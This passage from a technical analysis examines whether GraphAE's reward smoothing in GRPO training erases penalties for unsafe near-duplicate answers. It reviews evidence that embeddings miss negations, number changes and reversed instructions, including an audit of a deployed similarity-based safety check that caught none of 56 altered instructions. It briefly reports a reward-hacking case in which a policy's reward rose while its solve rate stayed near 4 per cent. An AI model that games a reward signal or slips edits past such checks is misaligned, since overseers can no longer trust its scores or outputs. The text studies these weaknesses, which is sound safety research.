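These groups are tidier than real ones, but the amount of smoothing is realistic. Li and colleagues describe four answers whose rewards GraphAE changed, and the nearest neighbours had edge weights between 0.757 and 0.903. One of the four, about the well-being of startup founders, had a reward of 0.874, while its nearest neighbour had 1.701. Smoothing raised the lower reward to 1.474, which is 73 per cent of the way to the neighbour's original score. In the six-and-two group, the overdose answer's reward moved 65 per cent of the way towards those of its safe neighbours.

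Li and colleagues treat the startup answer's low score as a reward model error, and they may well be right, since the answer had much the same structure as its better-scoring neighbour. But the formula would have raised the score by the same amount if it had been low because of one false statistic.

An average of 6.25 per cent of pairs changing order doesn't rule out groups like the first case. In that case, the overdose answer overtakes both weak replies and no other pair changes order, so two of the 28 pairs reverse. That is 7.1 per cent, close to the average. With four near-duplicates and the narrower bandwidth, the overdose answer overtakes four weak replies, and 14.3 per cent of pairs reverse.

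### Methods that don't standardise

Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that Dr. GRPO and RLOO use nearly the same advantage. Dr. GRPO's advantage is each reward minus the group's mean reward. RLOO's advantage is that number multiplied by G/(G − 1), where G is the group size, so the multiplier is 8/7 in a group of eight.

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation doesn't change the sign of any answer's advantage, because the standard deviation is always positive. The overdose answer still has a small positive advantage in the third case. The size of the advantages does change, because the division would have widened the gaps that averaging shrank.

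In the group of seven safe answers and one overdose answer, where standardisation gave complete protection, the unstandardised penalty shrinks from −0.875 to −0.15. With four near-duplicates and the median bandwidth, it shrinks from −0.475 to −0.054, leaving only 11 per cent. The safe answers' advantage also shrinks, from 0.525 to 0.081, so the whole prompt has less influence on training. With six near-duplicates, the penalty shrinks from −0.675 to −0.021, while the weak replies' penalty stays at −0.475.

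Smoothing shrinks the spread of rewards by about 85 per cent in the group with four near-duplicates and the median bandwidth, but by 33 per cent in the group with six. A higher learning rate can't make up for both losses, because it scales the updates from every group by the same factor. Dividing by a standard deviation taken over a whole batch of prompts, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes as the usual practice in reinforcement learning, has the same problem because every group shares one divisor.

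That paper introduced Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation because dividing by a small number gives extra weight to prompts whose answers all scored about the same. This is a fair objection to relying on standardisation here. In the group with four near-duplicates and the median bandwidth, smoothing leaves a standard deviation of 0.06, so standardisation multiplies every remaining difference by 16. This makes the overdose penalty large again, but it would magnify any remaining noise just as much.

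### One safe answer among unsafe ones

The model may also get the dose wrong most of the time. Suppose five of the six near-duplicates contain the extra zero and score 0, while one has the right dose and scores 1. The two unrelated replies are decent and score 0.8. Each reward is 1 minus its value in the first case, so every advantage keeps its size and changes sign. Averaging lowers the safe answer's advantage from +1.59 to +0.08. The overdose answers' advantage stays negative, going from −0.77 to −0.69, and the unrelated replies gain most of the encouragement that the safe answer loses.

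This could slow learning on the mistakes the model makes most often. When a model usually makes a mistake, plain GRPO gives the rare correct answer a large advantage. Smoothing discounts that answer's high score as if it were an error, because its neighbours scored badly. With λ = 2, the safe answer's advantage would be −0.21, and training would push the model away from the only correct dose among the six.

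But the safe answer can also keep almost all of its advantage. If the two unrelated replies ramble and score 0.2, the safe answer's advantage only falls from +2.55 to +2.41. The unrelated replies' reward is close to the average reward of the six near-duplicates, so nearly all the variation in the group comes from the difference between the safe answer and the unsafe ones. Smoothing shrinks that difference, and standardisation restores most of it.

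## Whether text embeddings register the edit

The calculations so far assumed that the two answers in a near-duplicate pair have almost the same embedding. Whether they do depends on the encoder, the model that turns a text into an embedding. Most published tests use general-purpose encoders built for searching and comparing texts, but GraphAE takes its embeddings from a reward model, so these tests are only indirect evidence about it.

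### How far apart is far enough

What a cosine similarity of 0.96 means depends on the encoder. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, compared random pairs of Reddit comments. The average similarity was 0.11 with the mpnet encoder, 0.52 with BGE and 0.92 with DeBERTa, which was not trained to compare sentences.

GraphAE's edge weight gets around this by comparing each distance with the group's median distance. If we scale all embeddings to length 1, the squared distance between two answers is 2(1 − s), where s is their cosine similarity. With m as the similarity of a pair at the median distance, the edge weight becomes

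exp(−(1 − s) / (2(1 − m)))

Suppose m is 0.8, which is plausible for one model's answers to one prompt. A near-duplicate pair with a similarity of 0.96 then has an edge weight of 0.90. By the gap rule, with λ = 1 and no other neighbours, 36 per cent of the reward gap between the two answers remains. If their embeddings were identical, 33 per cent would remain, so the encoder's slight response to the edit makes almost no difference.

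Even if the edit moved the answer by the full median distance, only 45 per cent of the gap would remain. Keeping 90 per cent would require the two answers to be about 2.4 times the median distance apart, at a cosine similarity of about −0.16, which is unrealistic for texts that differ by one word. The encoder would therefore have to place the two answers much farther apart than it places ordinary rewordings, not merely register the edit.

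### Why wording and meaning come apart

Text embeddings tend to change less when an instruction is reversed than when it is faithfully restated, partly because of how people write. People usually reverse an instruction by adding or replacing a single word, whereas restating it in fresh words means replacing most of them. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) measured this difference with Jaccard overlap, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. Reversed instructions had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements had about 0.06. In all 180 comparisons, the restatement moved the embedding farther than the reversal did, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3.

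Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, found a similar pattern in sentences that a language model wrote around 1,200 chosen words. They measured the angle between the embeddings of the original and altered sentences. With Llama 3, replacing a word with its opposite gave an average angle of 17 degrees, adding a negation 22 degrees, and paraphrasing 27 degrees. Paraphrases produced a larger angle than opposites in all seven models and than negations in six.

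Researchers have known about the problem for years. The PAWS dataset, released in 2019, contains sentence pairs that share most of their words but differ in meaning, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Frias reports that models did badly on such pairs until they were trained on them. Frias also cites a 2019 study of biomedical text by Blagec and colleagues, which found average similarities of 0.93 to 0.999 between sentences and their negations or opposites, higher than for pairs with nearly the same meaning.

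### A deployed check that caught nothing

Frias also audited a safety check in a working AI agent system. The check compared a rewritten instruction with the original and flagged it if their cosine similarity fell below 0.60. It caught none of the 56 meaning-breaking changes Frias tested. One original began "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness", and changing "withhold" to "administer" left a similarity of 0.9608.

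The check caught none of the 56 altered instructions partly because its threshold was too low. Their similarities ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997, all above the threshold, and the check also passed all 15 faithful rewrites in the test. But a better threshold would not have fixed the check. Even when Frias chose the threshold on the test data itself, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of bad changes caught and the share of faithful rewrites passed) never exceeded 0.58, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

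The results varied by the kind of change. In the table, AUROC is the chance that a meaning-breaking change moved the embedding further than a faithful rewrite did. Frias used two sets of texts. The first came from the original project and had 26 changes and 5 faithful rewrites. The second was a held-out set from a separate writing session, with 30 changes and 10 faithful rewrites.

| Kind of change | AUROC, original set | AUROC, held-out set |
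|---|---|---|
| Weakened obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

An AUROC of zero means every weakened obligation had a higher similarity score than every faithful rewrite. The exact figures are unreliable with so few texts, but the same two kinds of change had the lowest AUROCs in both sets. Negation, the usual example of what embeddings miss, had a higher AUROC than either, though still slightly worse than guessing.

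### The same test with balanced wording

A comparison like this confounds meaning with wording, because the bad changes share more words with the original than the faithful rewrites do. Frias therefore built a second test with a 2×2 design. Each original sentence was paired with four variants, which had either the same or the opposite meaning, in either similar or different wording. Each of the two tasks had ten originals, which makes 80 pairs. One task was to tell whether two hypotheses were the same, and the other was to tell whether a rewrite kept a constraint.

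Frias tested nine encoder configurations, built from seven models, on two tasks. When the comparison included only similarly worded opposites and differently worded agreements, the AUROC was exactly zero in 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, and at most 0.04 in the others. When it included only pairs with about the same word overlap, the AUROC ranged from 0.440 to 0.815, with a median of roughly 0.73 for each task. The encoder in the deployed check scored 0.535 and 0.440, no better than guessing.

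The best encoders did considerably better on the most relevant comparison, between a full reversal and a paraphrase that each share about 72 per cent of their words with the original. BGE reached an AUROC of 0.900 on the hypotheses and 0.790 on the constraints, and mxbai reached 0.895 and 0.820. In 29 of 36 comparisons with equal overlap, reversing the meaning moved the embedding more than paraphrasing did. Good encoders therefore do represent the difference between an instruction and its opposite, and some of the "blindness" in earlier studies comes from how researchers built their tests.

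This evidence is thin on both sides. Each cell of the design has only ten pairs, and the confidence interval for most cells includes chance. BGE's score of 0.900 has an interval from 0.73 to 1.00. One language model generated the texts, which are all short instructions about software or clinical work, and one annotator did all the labelling.

The balanced test is also less reassuring for reward sharing than it looks, because the wording in a group of sampled answers isn't balanced. An unsafe near-duplicate shares nearly all its words with the safe version, while other safe answers may phrase the same advice quite differently. The unsafe answer can then be more strongly connected to its safe version than two safe answers are to each other.

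AUROC also measures only the order of the similarities, whereas an edge weight depends on their size. Frias found that pairs with the same meaning and pairs with opposite meanings differed in similarity by an average of 0.0009 to 0.087, depending on the encoder. In the earlier example with a median similarity of 0.8, lowering a pair's similarity by the largest of these differences, from 0.96 to 0.873, would reduce its edge weight from 0.90 to 0.73. About 41 per cent of the reward gap would then remain, instead of 36 per cent.

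### Three repairs that failed

Frias tried three ways to fix the deployed check, and all of them failed on the held-out texts.

Replacing the encoder with mxbai, one of the best in the balanced test, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.485 on the original texts and 0.433 on the held-out ones. Mxbai could tell reversals from paraphrases when their overlap was equal, but in ordinary texts it isn't, and the difference in wording outweighed the difference in meaning.

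The next repair added word overlap as a second input so that the check could correct for it. Frias had predicted that this would work. The check scored 0.750 on the original texts but only 0.533 on the held-out ones. The faithful rewrites' word overlap with their sources ranged from 0.11 to 0.50 in the original set and from 0.06 to 0.79 in the held-out set, so a correction that suited the original texts didn't suit the held-out ones.

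The last repair replaced embeddings with a model that reads both texts together and judges whether one follows from the other. Its AUROC fell from 0.831 to 0.533, with a confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.71. That interval is too wide to rule out such models, and Frias still considers judging texts in pairs promising. But both this repair and the one before it would have seemed to work if they had been tested only on their own examples.

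### Negation

Larger studies of negation have found more favourable results than the early ones did. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested eight modern encoders on a sentence, a paraphrase that is close by human standards, and a version of the sentence with a simple negation. On average, the paraphrase was closer than the negated version to the original in 77 per cent of cases, ranging from 73 per cent for the weakest encoder to 84 per cent for mxbai.

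Individual examples can look much worse. For Cao's sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", paraphrased as "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", eight of nine encoders gave the negated sentence a higher similarity than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave a tie. When Cao used looser paraphrases, rated by people at 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1 for similarity, the negated sentence was closer about half the time. So the result depends on how heavily the paraphrase rewords the original, which probably explains most of the difference between Cao's 77 per cent and Frias's 180 out of 180.

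A harder test combines negations with opposites, as in "not bad" for "good", and the encoder must pick the correct paraphrase from three options. The eight encoders Cao tested averaged 59 per cent, compared with 33 for guessing. The older mpnet scored 31 per cent, while a newer encoder based on a 7-billion-parameter language model scored 82.

Cao then gave more weight to the embedding dimensions that best separated paraphrases from negations. Learning these weights from 200 examples raised the average from 59 to 74 per cent without changing the encoders. The embeddings therefore already contained information about negation, but it had little effect on the cosine similarity. Alshehri, Yang and colleagues reached the same conclusion about models that match images with text in *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026).

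In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026) used one-word insertions instead of paraphrases. They added either "not" or a harmless "a" or "the" to the same sentences, then measured how much the two sets of similarity scores overlapped, from 0 for complete separation to 1 for no difference. On short Dutch descriptions of skills, the overlap was only 0.02 for a Dutch encoder. On short English web sentences, it was 0.36 for the best encoder, LaBSE, and about 0.95 for two others.

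The words were inserted at random positions, though, which often produced broken sentences. This may partly explain the poor scores, especially since one of the weak encoders gave some of these one-word changes a similarity near −1.

### Numbers

Encoders handle numbers worse than negation. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For the question "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gave Alice a 20 per cent stake and the other gave her 5 per cent. The 13 encoders they tested placed the correct answer closer to the question 54 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Encoders built from large language models averaged 56 per cent, and older designs averaged 51. Accuracy was highest, at 62 per cent, for numbers such as 0.8, and no better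 than chance for four-digit numbers.

This task requires more than reward sharing does, since an encoder could place 20 per cent and 5 per cent far apart and still fail to identify which is over 15. Deng and colleagues also measured similarity directly. They put each number from 1 to 1,000 into the same sentence about a shareholding and compared each version with the next. The similarities were almost all close to 1, and much closer than those for the bare numbers. That is reasonable for 20 and 21, which mean nearly the same thing, but it also suggests that the surrounding words account for most of the embedding.

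*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) compared the similarity of number pairs in encoders' embeddings with how close the numbers are in value and how alike they look as text. Value mattered more than appearance in only five of the encoders. In the rest, numbers that shared digits or word pieces often had more similar embeddings than numbers of similar size. Adding a zero to a dose multiplies it by ten but keeps every original digit, so these encoders would probably place 400 and 4,000 milligrams closer together than their values justify.

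Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) give a more vivid example in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, although they were checking something else. They used SONAR, an encoder that can also turn embeddings back into text. They added a little random noise to the embedding of a sentence about the cost of a regulation and decoded it ten times. All ten versions kept the main estimate of 29 million dollars, and most kept nearly all the wording. But none kept the stated range of 7.7 to 87 million dollars, which became 77 to 87 million in some versions and 7,700 to 8,700 dollars in another. Sentences that state very different amounts can therefore have embeddings that are very close together. They didn't show a decoding without noise, so some of these errors may come from the decoder.

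### Medical reports

The most relevant tests for the painkiller example come from radiology, where a report can be nearly perfect except for one wrong word. *QureRadEmbed* (Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a general encoder, on short descriptions of findings. The encoder had to place a description closer to one that agreed with it than to one that differed in a single detail. It did so 52 per cent of the time when the detail was size, and 66 per cent when it was the side of the body.

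Prabhu and colleagues then trained the encoder on millions of examples designed to teach it such details. Its accuracy on short descriptions rose to 99.6 per cent, averaged over ten kinds of detail. They also tested whether the encoder rated a whole report with an error in one sentence as less similar to the original than a harmless rewrite. When the rewrite only replaced words with synonyms, the encoder did so 91 per cent of the time, up from 57 per cent before training.

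When the rewrite was a full paraphrase, the trained encoder's accuracy was 54 per cent on both X-ray and CT reports, little better than chance. For errors that swapped left and right, accuracy was only 9.7 per cent on X-ray reports and 7.4 per cent on CT reports. A report that put the disease on the wrong side of the body almost always scored as more similar to the original than a correct paraphrase did.

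The trained encoder also had trouble when several details changed at once. Before the last stage of training, differences in size, severity or count could hide a mismatch between left and right. That stage largely fixed the problem, but accuracy on an older test of size differences fell from 99.8 to 70.7 per cent. A single similarity score combines every difference between two texts, so making it more sensitive to one detail can make it less sensitive to another.

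*Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) also warns that medical texts with high embedding similarity may not be clinically equivalent. Language models asked to score similarity can miss such differences too. In *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER* (2025), Llama 3.1 gave a score of 8 or more when "back muscle spasm" became "no back muscle spasm".

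Recent evidence on swapped names or roles, the kind of error in PAWS, is weaker. Mahajan and colleagues tested sentences with words in the wrong order. Two encoders trained to compare sentences gave average angles of 15 and 19 degrees, smaller than for paraphrases, while Llama 2 gave 52 degrees, about twice its angle for paraphrases. But the test combined swaps of one or two words with whole-sentence scrambles, and a scrambled sentence is much easier to notice than a fluent one with two names exchanged.

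Changed numbers seem to be the edits most at risk of being erased, since embeddings registered them poorly in finance, in radiology and in Frias's instructions. Swapping left and right is about as risky when the rest of a medical text stays the same. Weakened obligations may be as risky too, but only Frias's small audit tested them. Simple negation is less risky with a strong modern encoder, but a negated answer will usually still be similar enough to the original to share most of its reward.

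No published minimal-pair test of embeddings appears to cover the safety advice chatbots give the public. Radiology reports are a fair substitute for a long answer with one wrong detail, but their fixed templates make different reports unusually similar.

### Longer answers

Most of these tests used single sentences, while a chatbot's answer often runs to several paragraphs. A small edit probably moves the embedding of a longer text less, because many encoders compute a vector for each token and then average them, a step called pooling. If an edit changes only one token's vector, the average moves by that change divided by the number of tokens, so the same edit moves the embedding a tenth as far in an answer ten times as long.

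Real encoders don't follow this rule exactly, because each token's vector also depends on the words around it. GraphAE and QureRadEmbed don't average at all; they use the last token's vector, which could keep a detail from anywhere in the text. But QureRadEmbed almost always separated left from right in short descriptions and usually failed to in whole reports. When Prabhu and colleagues compared the reports sentence by sentence, success on left–right errors rose from 9.7 to 45 per cent for X-rays and from 7.4 to 63 per cent for CT scans. So the encoder could register many of these errors, but the rest of the report diluted their effect.

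Keuren and colleagues found dilution over a smaller range of lengths. With LaBSE, the overlap between "not" and a harmless insertion rose from 0.36 in short English sentences to 0.56 in English sentences of all lengths. With the Dutch encoder, it rose from 0.09 to 0.29 in Dutch sentences. Kersting and colleagues give an example of a very long sentence about research grants, where adding "not" left a similarity of 0.98 and adding the harmless "very well" left 0.96. This is a single case, and the harmless change added two words instead of one.

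Length can also make unrelated texts look more alike. Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 comments to different lengths, which kept the authors and topics fixed. As length increased from 10 to 150 words, average similarity rose from 0.45 to 0.61 with BGE but hardly changed with mpnet. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that embeddings converge because pooling blends the different ideas in a text, not because of length itself. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) found no single dimension of its embeddings that depended strongly on length, and concluded that length alone was unlikely to change the cosine much. Its encoder may behave more like mpnet than BGE.

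This general convergence would help GraphAE's formula a little, because a smaller median distance narrows the bandwidth and weakens the connection between near-duplicates. But the dilution from averaging can be much larger. Going from 10 to 150 words would shrink the typical distance between comments by about 16 per cent with BGE, while pure averaging would shrink the distance between two near-duplicates by 93 per cent. A wrong dose in a long, otherwise identical answer is therefore close to the worst case for a general-purpose encoder, because it combines a changed number with a lot of shared text.

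## Whether the reward model notices the edit

In GraphAE, a single hidden state from the reward model determines both an answer's score and its position in the graph, so an edit that changes the score must also change the position. General-purpose encoders, which often place a safe answer and its unsafe near-duplicate very close together, play no part in the scoring.

An unsafe answer may receive little or no penalty, either because the reward model didn't give it one or because averaging removed most of it. In both cases, the safe and unsafe versions end up with nearly equal rewards, and only the scores from before averaging show which problem occurred. The first problem calls for a better reward model, and the second for weaker smoothing or a different graph.

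### What a linear head guarantees

The reward model's last layer, its head, is usually linear: it multiplies each number in the hidden state z by a fixed weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b. If v is the list of weights, the score is

r = v·z + b

For two answers, the constant cancels:

r₁ − r₂ = v·(z₁ − z₂)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side can't be larger than the length of v times the length of z₁ − z₂. With Δr for the reward gap, it follows that

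‖z₁ − z₂‖ ≥ |Δr| / ‖v‖

So if the reward model penalises an edit, the two answers can't lie arbitrarily close together, and doubling the penalty doubles the minimum distance. Putting this distance into GraphAE's formula gives a ceiling on the edge weight:

K ≤ exp(−Δr² / (2σ²‖v‖²))

The guarantee works in one direction only. Two answers can be far apart and still get the same score if they differ only in ways that the head ignores.

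An external text encoder offers no such guarantee, because nothing connects its distances to the reward model's scores. It could give 400 and 4,000 milligrams almost the same embedding while the reward model scores them five points apart. The GraphAE variant that takes its hidden states from the model being trained also lacks this guarantee.

### Why the guarantee can be too weak

The ceiling depends on the penalty's size relative to σ‖v‖, the largest reward gap possible between two answers at the median distance. Most pairs at that distance have a much smaller gap, since their hidden states also differ in ways that don't affect the score. If the differences pointed in random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a typical gap would be about 1/64 of the maximum. An edit with a penalty equal to this typical gap could then lie at 1/64 of the median distance, where the edge weight is above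 0.999.

Real differences between answers aren't random, but GraphAE's four case studies allow a rough estimate. For each, Li and colleagues give the distance and edge weight between an answer and its nearest neighbour, which together determine the bandwidth. The two answers about startup founders have a reward gap of 0.827 and a distance of only 0.031, so ‖v‖ must be at least 27. A one-point penalty then guarantees a distance of only 0.037 between the original and edited answers.

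The table applies that distance to each of the four groups. The last column uses the gap rule with λ = 1 and no other neighbours.

| Prompt | Bandwidth | Ceiling on the edge weight | Share of the one-point gap left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup founders | 0.042 | 0.67 | 43% |
| Table of sums | 0.086 | 0.91 | 35% |
| Brain waves | 0.098 | 0.93 | 35% |
| Story about illusions | 0.134 | 0.96 | 34% |

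In three of the four groups, the guaranteed minimum is barely above the 33 per cent of the gap that would be left if the two hidden states were identical. A wider bandwidth makes the same edit look closer, so protection is weakest in a group of very different answers. The guarantee is stronger for larger penalties. In the group with the table of sums, a three-point penalty would lower the ceiling to 0.43 and leave at least 54 per cent of the gap.

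These are worst-case estimates. A real edit may move the answer farther than the minimum, but a weight vector longer than 27 would weaken the guarantee further. The published distances are very small for vectors of 4,096 numbers, so Li and colleagues may have rescaled the hidden states to a common length first. If they did, the bound holds only approximately.

### How closely distance follows reward

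Li and colleagues measured how closely the hidden-state distance between two answers correlates with the size of their reward gap. The correlation was 0.873 for their main reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, 0.861 for the Qwen3-8B model from the same family, and 0.712 for Eurus-RM-7B. If these are ordinary linear correlations, distance accounts for about 76 per cent of the variation in reward gaps with the main model and 51 per cent with Eurus.

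This correlation is encouraging because it suggests that answers with very different scores usually have hidden states that are far apart. But some of it is built in, since a linear head can't give very different scores to two answers whose hidden states are close. It also comes from ordinary pairs of answers, which probably include few minimal edits. Nobody appears to have published the hidden-state distances between safe answers and their unsafe near-duplicates for any of these models.

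A perfect correlation would not help GraphAE either. If distance were proportional to the reward gap, the graph would be the same as one built from the rewards alone, and the ablation with such a graph did about as well as plain GRPO. The method's benefit must come from pairs where distance and reward disagree. Some of these are answers with similar scores and distant hidden states, which GraphAE rightly keeps apart. Others are answers with close hidden states and different scores. An unsafe near-duplicate with a penalty would be one of these, so GraphAE could erase its penalty.

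### Two wrong answers that scored higher

In two of the case studies, the wrong answer started with the higher score. One was the wrong table of running totals described earlier, which scored 0.078 higher than the correct table. In the other case, the question was why people absorb information faster when their brain waves are at 4 to 8 hertz. The wrong answer confidently explained the supposed effect and scored 1.760. Its nearest neighbour, which said that current research doesn't support the claim, scored 1.577. The edge weight between the two answers was 0.839.

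Smoothing lowered the false explanation's score to 1.629, which is still 0.052 points above the correct answer's original score. As with the tables, Li and colleagues don't report whether the correct answer gained enough to overtake it.

Averaging can reverse such an order, but only if the two answers have different connections to the rest of the group. Let δₖ be the wrong answer's edge weight to some third answer k minus the correct answer's edge weight to it. Subtracting the two smoothing equations, as in the derivation of the gap rule, gives

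new lead × divisor = old lead + λ Σₖ δₖ (xₖ − m)

The lead is the wrong answer's reward minus the correct one's, and m is the average of their two new rewards. The divisor is the same as in the gap rule, but uses each outsider's average weight to the pair. Suppose one outsider's new reward is one point below m, and its weight to the wrong table is 0.1 higher than its weight to the correct one. With λ = 1, the sum is −0.1, which is enough to reverse a lead of 0.078.

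The closer the two answers are, the less this kind of repair can do. Their distances to any third answer can differ by no more than the distance between them, which limits δₖ to about 0.61 times that distance divided by the bandwidth. The limit is 0.27 for the two tables and 0.06 for a near-duplicate pair at a tenth of the median distance. For the near-duplicate pair, averaging would mostly shrink the wrong answer's lead without reversing it.

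The same formula can also undo a correct ranking. If the reward model gives the unsafe answer a small penalty, but that answer is slightly closer to some high-scoring answers, averaging can rank it above the safe version. The formula's only information about which answer is true comes from the reward model's scores and hidden states.

### How often reward models catch subtle errors

How often the first failure occurs depends on the reward model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a factuality test built from 475 questions by real users. The answers came from language models, some of which were told to make subtle factual errors, and the test includes an answer only if two other models agreed on whether it was accurate. A reward model must score the one accurate answer above three inaccurate ones, so guessing succeeds 25 per cent of the time.

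GraphAE's main reward model succeeded on 84.6 per cent of the questions and the Qwen3-8B model on 79.9 per cent. The best model in the published comparison reached 87.2 per cent. So even a strong reward model put an inaccurate answer first about 15 times in 100. The main model scored 96.7 per cent on the benchmark's safety questions, but those test whether it correctly favours helping or refusing, not whether it detects a wrong dose.

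The factuality score may overstate how well the model would catch a single wrong digit. Dropping answers the two judges disagreed on probably removed some of the subtlest errors, and the inaccurate answers can differ from the accurate one in many ways besides the error. The labels aren't perfect either. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged six safety questions as mislabelled or debatable, the fewest in any of the five parts it reviewed. In one, the answer labelled correct refuses to write a *Game of Thrones* script. Still, the Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* page, which covers 188 models, lists the benchmark as not yet saturated.

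An older benchmark, RM-Bench, uses answer pairs that are closer to near-duplicates. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) explain in *Patterning in Practice* that each of its 129 chat questions comes with a good answer from GPT-4o and a version of that answer into which the developers injected factual errors. The benchmark also covers code, maths and safety, and it presents each answer in three styles, from short and plain to long and formatted. A reward model that guessed would score 50 per cent.

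When both answers had the same style, GraphAE's main reward model chose the correct one 95.0 per cent of the time over all four subjects, and the Qwen3-8B model did so 85.7 per cent of the time. When the wrong answer was longer or better formatted, the figures were 86.5 and 70.1 per cent. The Qwen3-8B model made nearly three times as many mistakes on answers of matching style, although its correlation between distance and reward was almost as high. That correlation only compares a reward model's hidden states with its own scores, so it doesn't measure whether the scores are right.

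Results for the chat questions alone are worse. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Eurus-RM-7B scored 59.9 per cent on chat, not far above guessing, but 86.5 per cent on safety. On chat, GPT-4o scored 67.2 per cent, and the paper's own model, which lists the differences between two answers before judging them, scored 73.1. The Skywork models probably do better, given their high overall scores. Eurus is also the weakest of GraphAE's three reward models on RewardBench 2. It averages 58.1 per cent, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), compared with 84.1 for the main Skywork model.

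### Wrong steps and wrong numbers

Accuracy records which answer scored higher but not by how much, and the effect of averaging depends heavily on the size of the penalty. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) altered maths solutions or questions and measured the average change in the overall score from two process reward models, which score each step of a solution from 0 to 1.

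| Change | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Solution rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| False assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Numbers changed in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |

On average, both models rightly ignored rephrasing, but the Skywork model barely penalised a false assumption. The penalties also varied a lot between solutions. The Qwen model took a full point off some solutions with a false assumption and almost nothing off others.

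A smaller penalty reduces the distance that a linear head guarantees, and in the earlier group with six near-duplicates, averaging produced a positive advantage only when the penalty was weak. GraphAE doesn't use process reward models, so these figures only indicate how uneven penalties can be.

Training can also go wrong without any averaging. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model with plain GRPO on scores from a smaller Skywork process model. The language model's reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but it never solved more than about 4 per cent of the competition problems it was training on.

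Changed numbers drew the largest penalties here, whereas text encoders handled numbers especially badly. Language models acting as judges also detect changed numbers well. In *C2-Faith* (2026), judges checking a chain of reasoning for a faulty step caught 93.1 per cent of swapped numbers and 94.9 per cent of swapped operators, but only 81.1 per cent of moderate rewrites. Swapped numbers and operators are probably easier to catch because the surrounding text exposes the error. If a question gives 8 miles and the solution uses 3, or a sum doesn't add up, a careful reader can spot the mistake without outside knowledge.

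A wrong dose usually contradicts nothing else in the answer, so the reward model can detect the error only if it has learned the correct dose. Swapped names pose the same difficulty. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) asked Gemini-3-Flash to improve answers that each contained one planted error. Without a hint, the model repaired 75.0 per cent of swapped names and other entities, the lowest rate among the four kinds of error, and 81.7 per cent of all errors. With a hint from the user, these rates rose to 84.4 and 90.9 per cent.

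### Altered answers in safety tests

Safety datasets have produced failures too, mostly of a different kind. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) trained reward models on two human preference datasets about harmful and harmless answers, then searched for answers that the models scored wrongly. They had a language model write safe answers token by token, each time choosing the token that most lowered the reward from among the likely ones, so that the text stayed fluent. Some of these safe answers scored below harmful ones. When they instead had it write harmful answers with tokens that raised the reward, some scored above safe ones.

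They then created such failures from 5 per cent of the training pairs and retrained the reward models with the correct labels. On average, the new models were less affected by padding, repetition, capital letters and misspelt harmful words, and they were about as accurate as before on unaltered answers. But all these changes leave a harmful answer harmful, so they test whether the score correctly stays the same, not whether it drops when a small edit makes an answer unsafe.

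*Reward Auditor* (2025) also altered the inputs and found that nearly all the reward models it examined were at high risk of becoming unreliable on safety questions. For some models, the measured risk was several times higher on RewardBench 2 than on RM-Bench, so a good result on one safety test may not carry over to another.

Further training can also weaken a model's judgement of safety. *VERA* (2026) adapted language-model judges to general preferences, without any safety objective. Accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 fell from 81.43 to 50.36 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter judge, and from 81.09 to 57.29 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter judge. Developers would therefore need to repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning a reward model.

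Attempts to make reward models less sensitive to style carry a related risk. *DynaCF* (2026) changes surface features of a good answer and gives less weight to training examples where the score changes a lot as a result. The method assumes that the altered answer is as good as the original, so it discards altered answers that share too few words with the original and, for maths and code, any in which a number has changed. It doesn't check numbers in ordinary chat, so a changed dose could pass the word-overlap test and be treated as a change of style.

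## What graph research says about averaging unlike neighbours

An unsafe near-duplicate has neighbours that deserve a different score from its own. Graph neural network researchers have studied a similar problem for years, and their experiments help show when averaging over neighbours does harm.

A graph neural network makes a prediction about each item, or node, in a graph. In Cora, a standard test graph, the nodes are 2,708 research papers, the connections are citations, and the network predicts each paper's subject. Each node starts with a list of numbers describing it, called its features. *The Oversmoothing Fallacy* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) divides each layer of such a network into three steps: averaging a node's features with those of its neighbours, multiplying the result by learned weights, and setting negative numbers to zero. Only the averaging has a counterpart in GraphAE's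 reward smoothing.

### How repeated averaging removes differences

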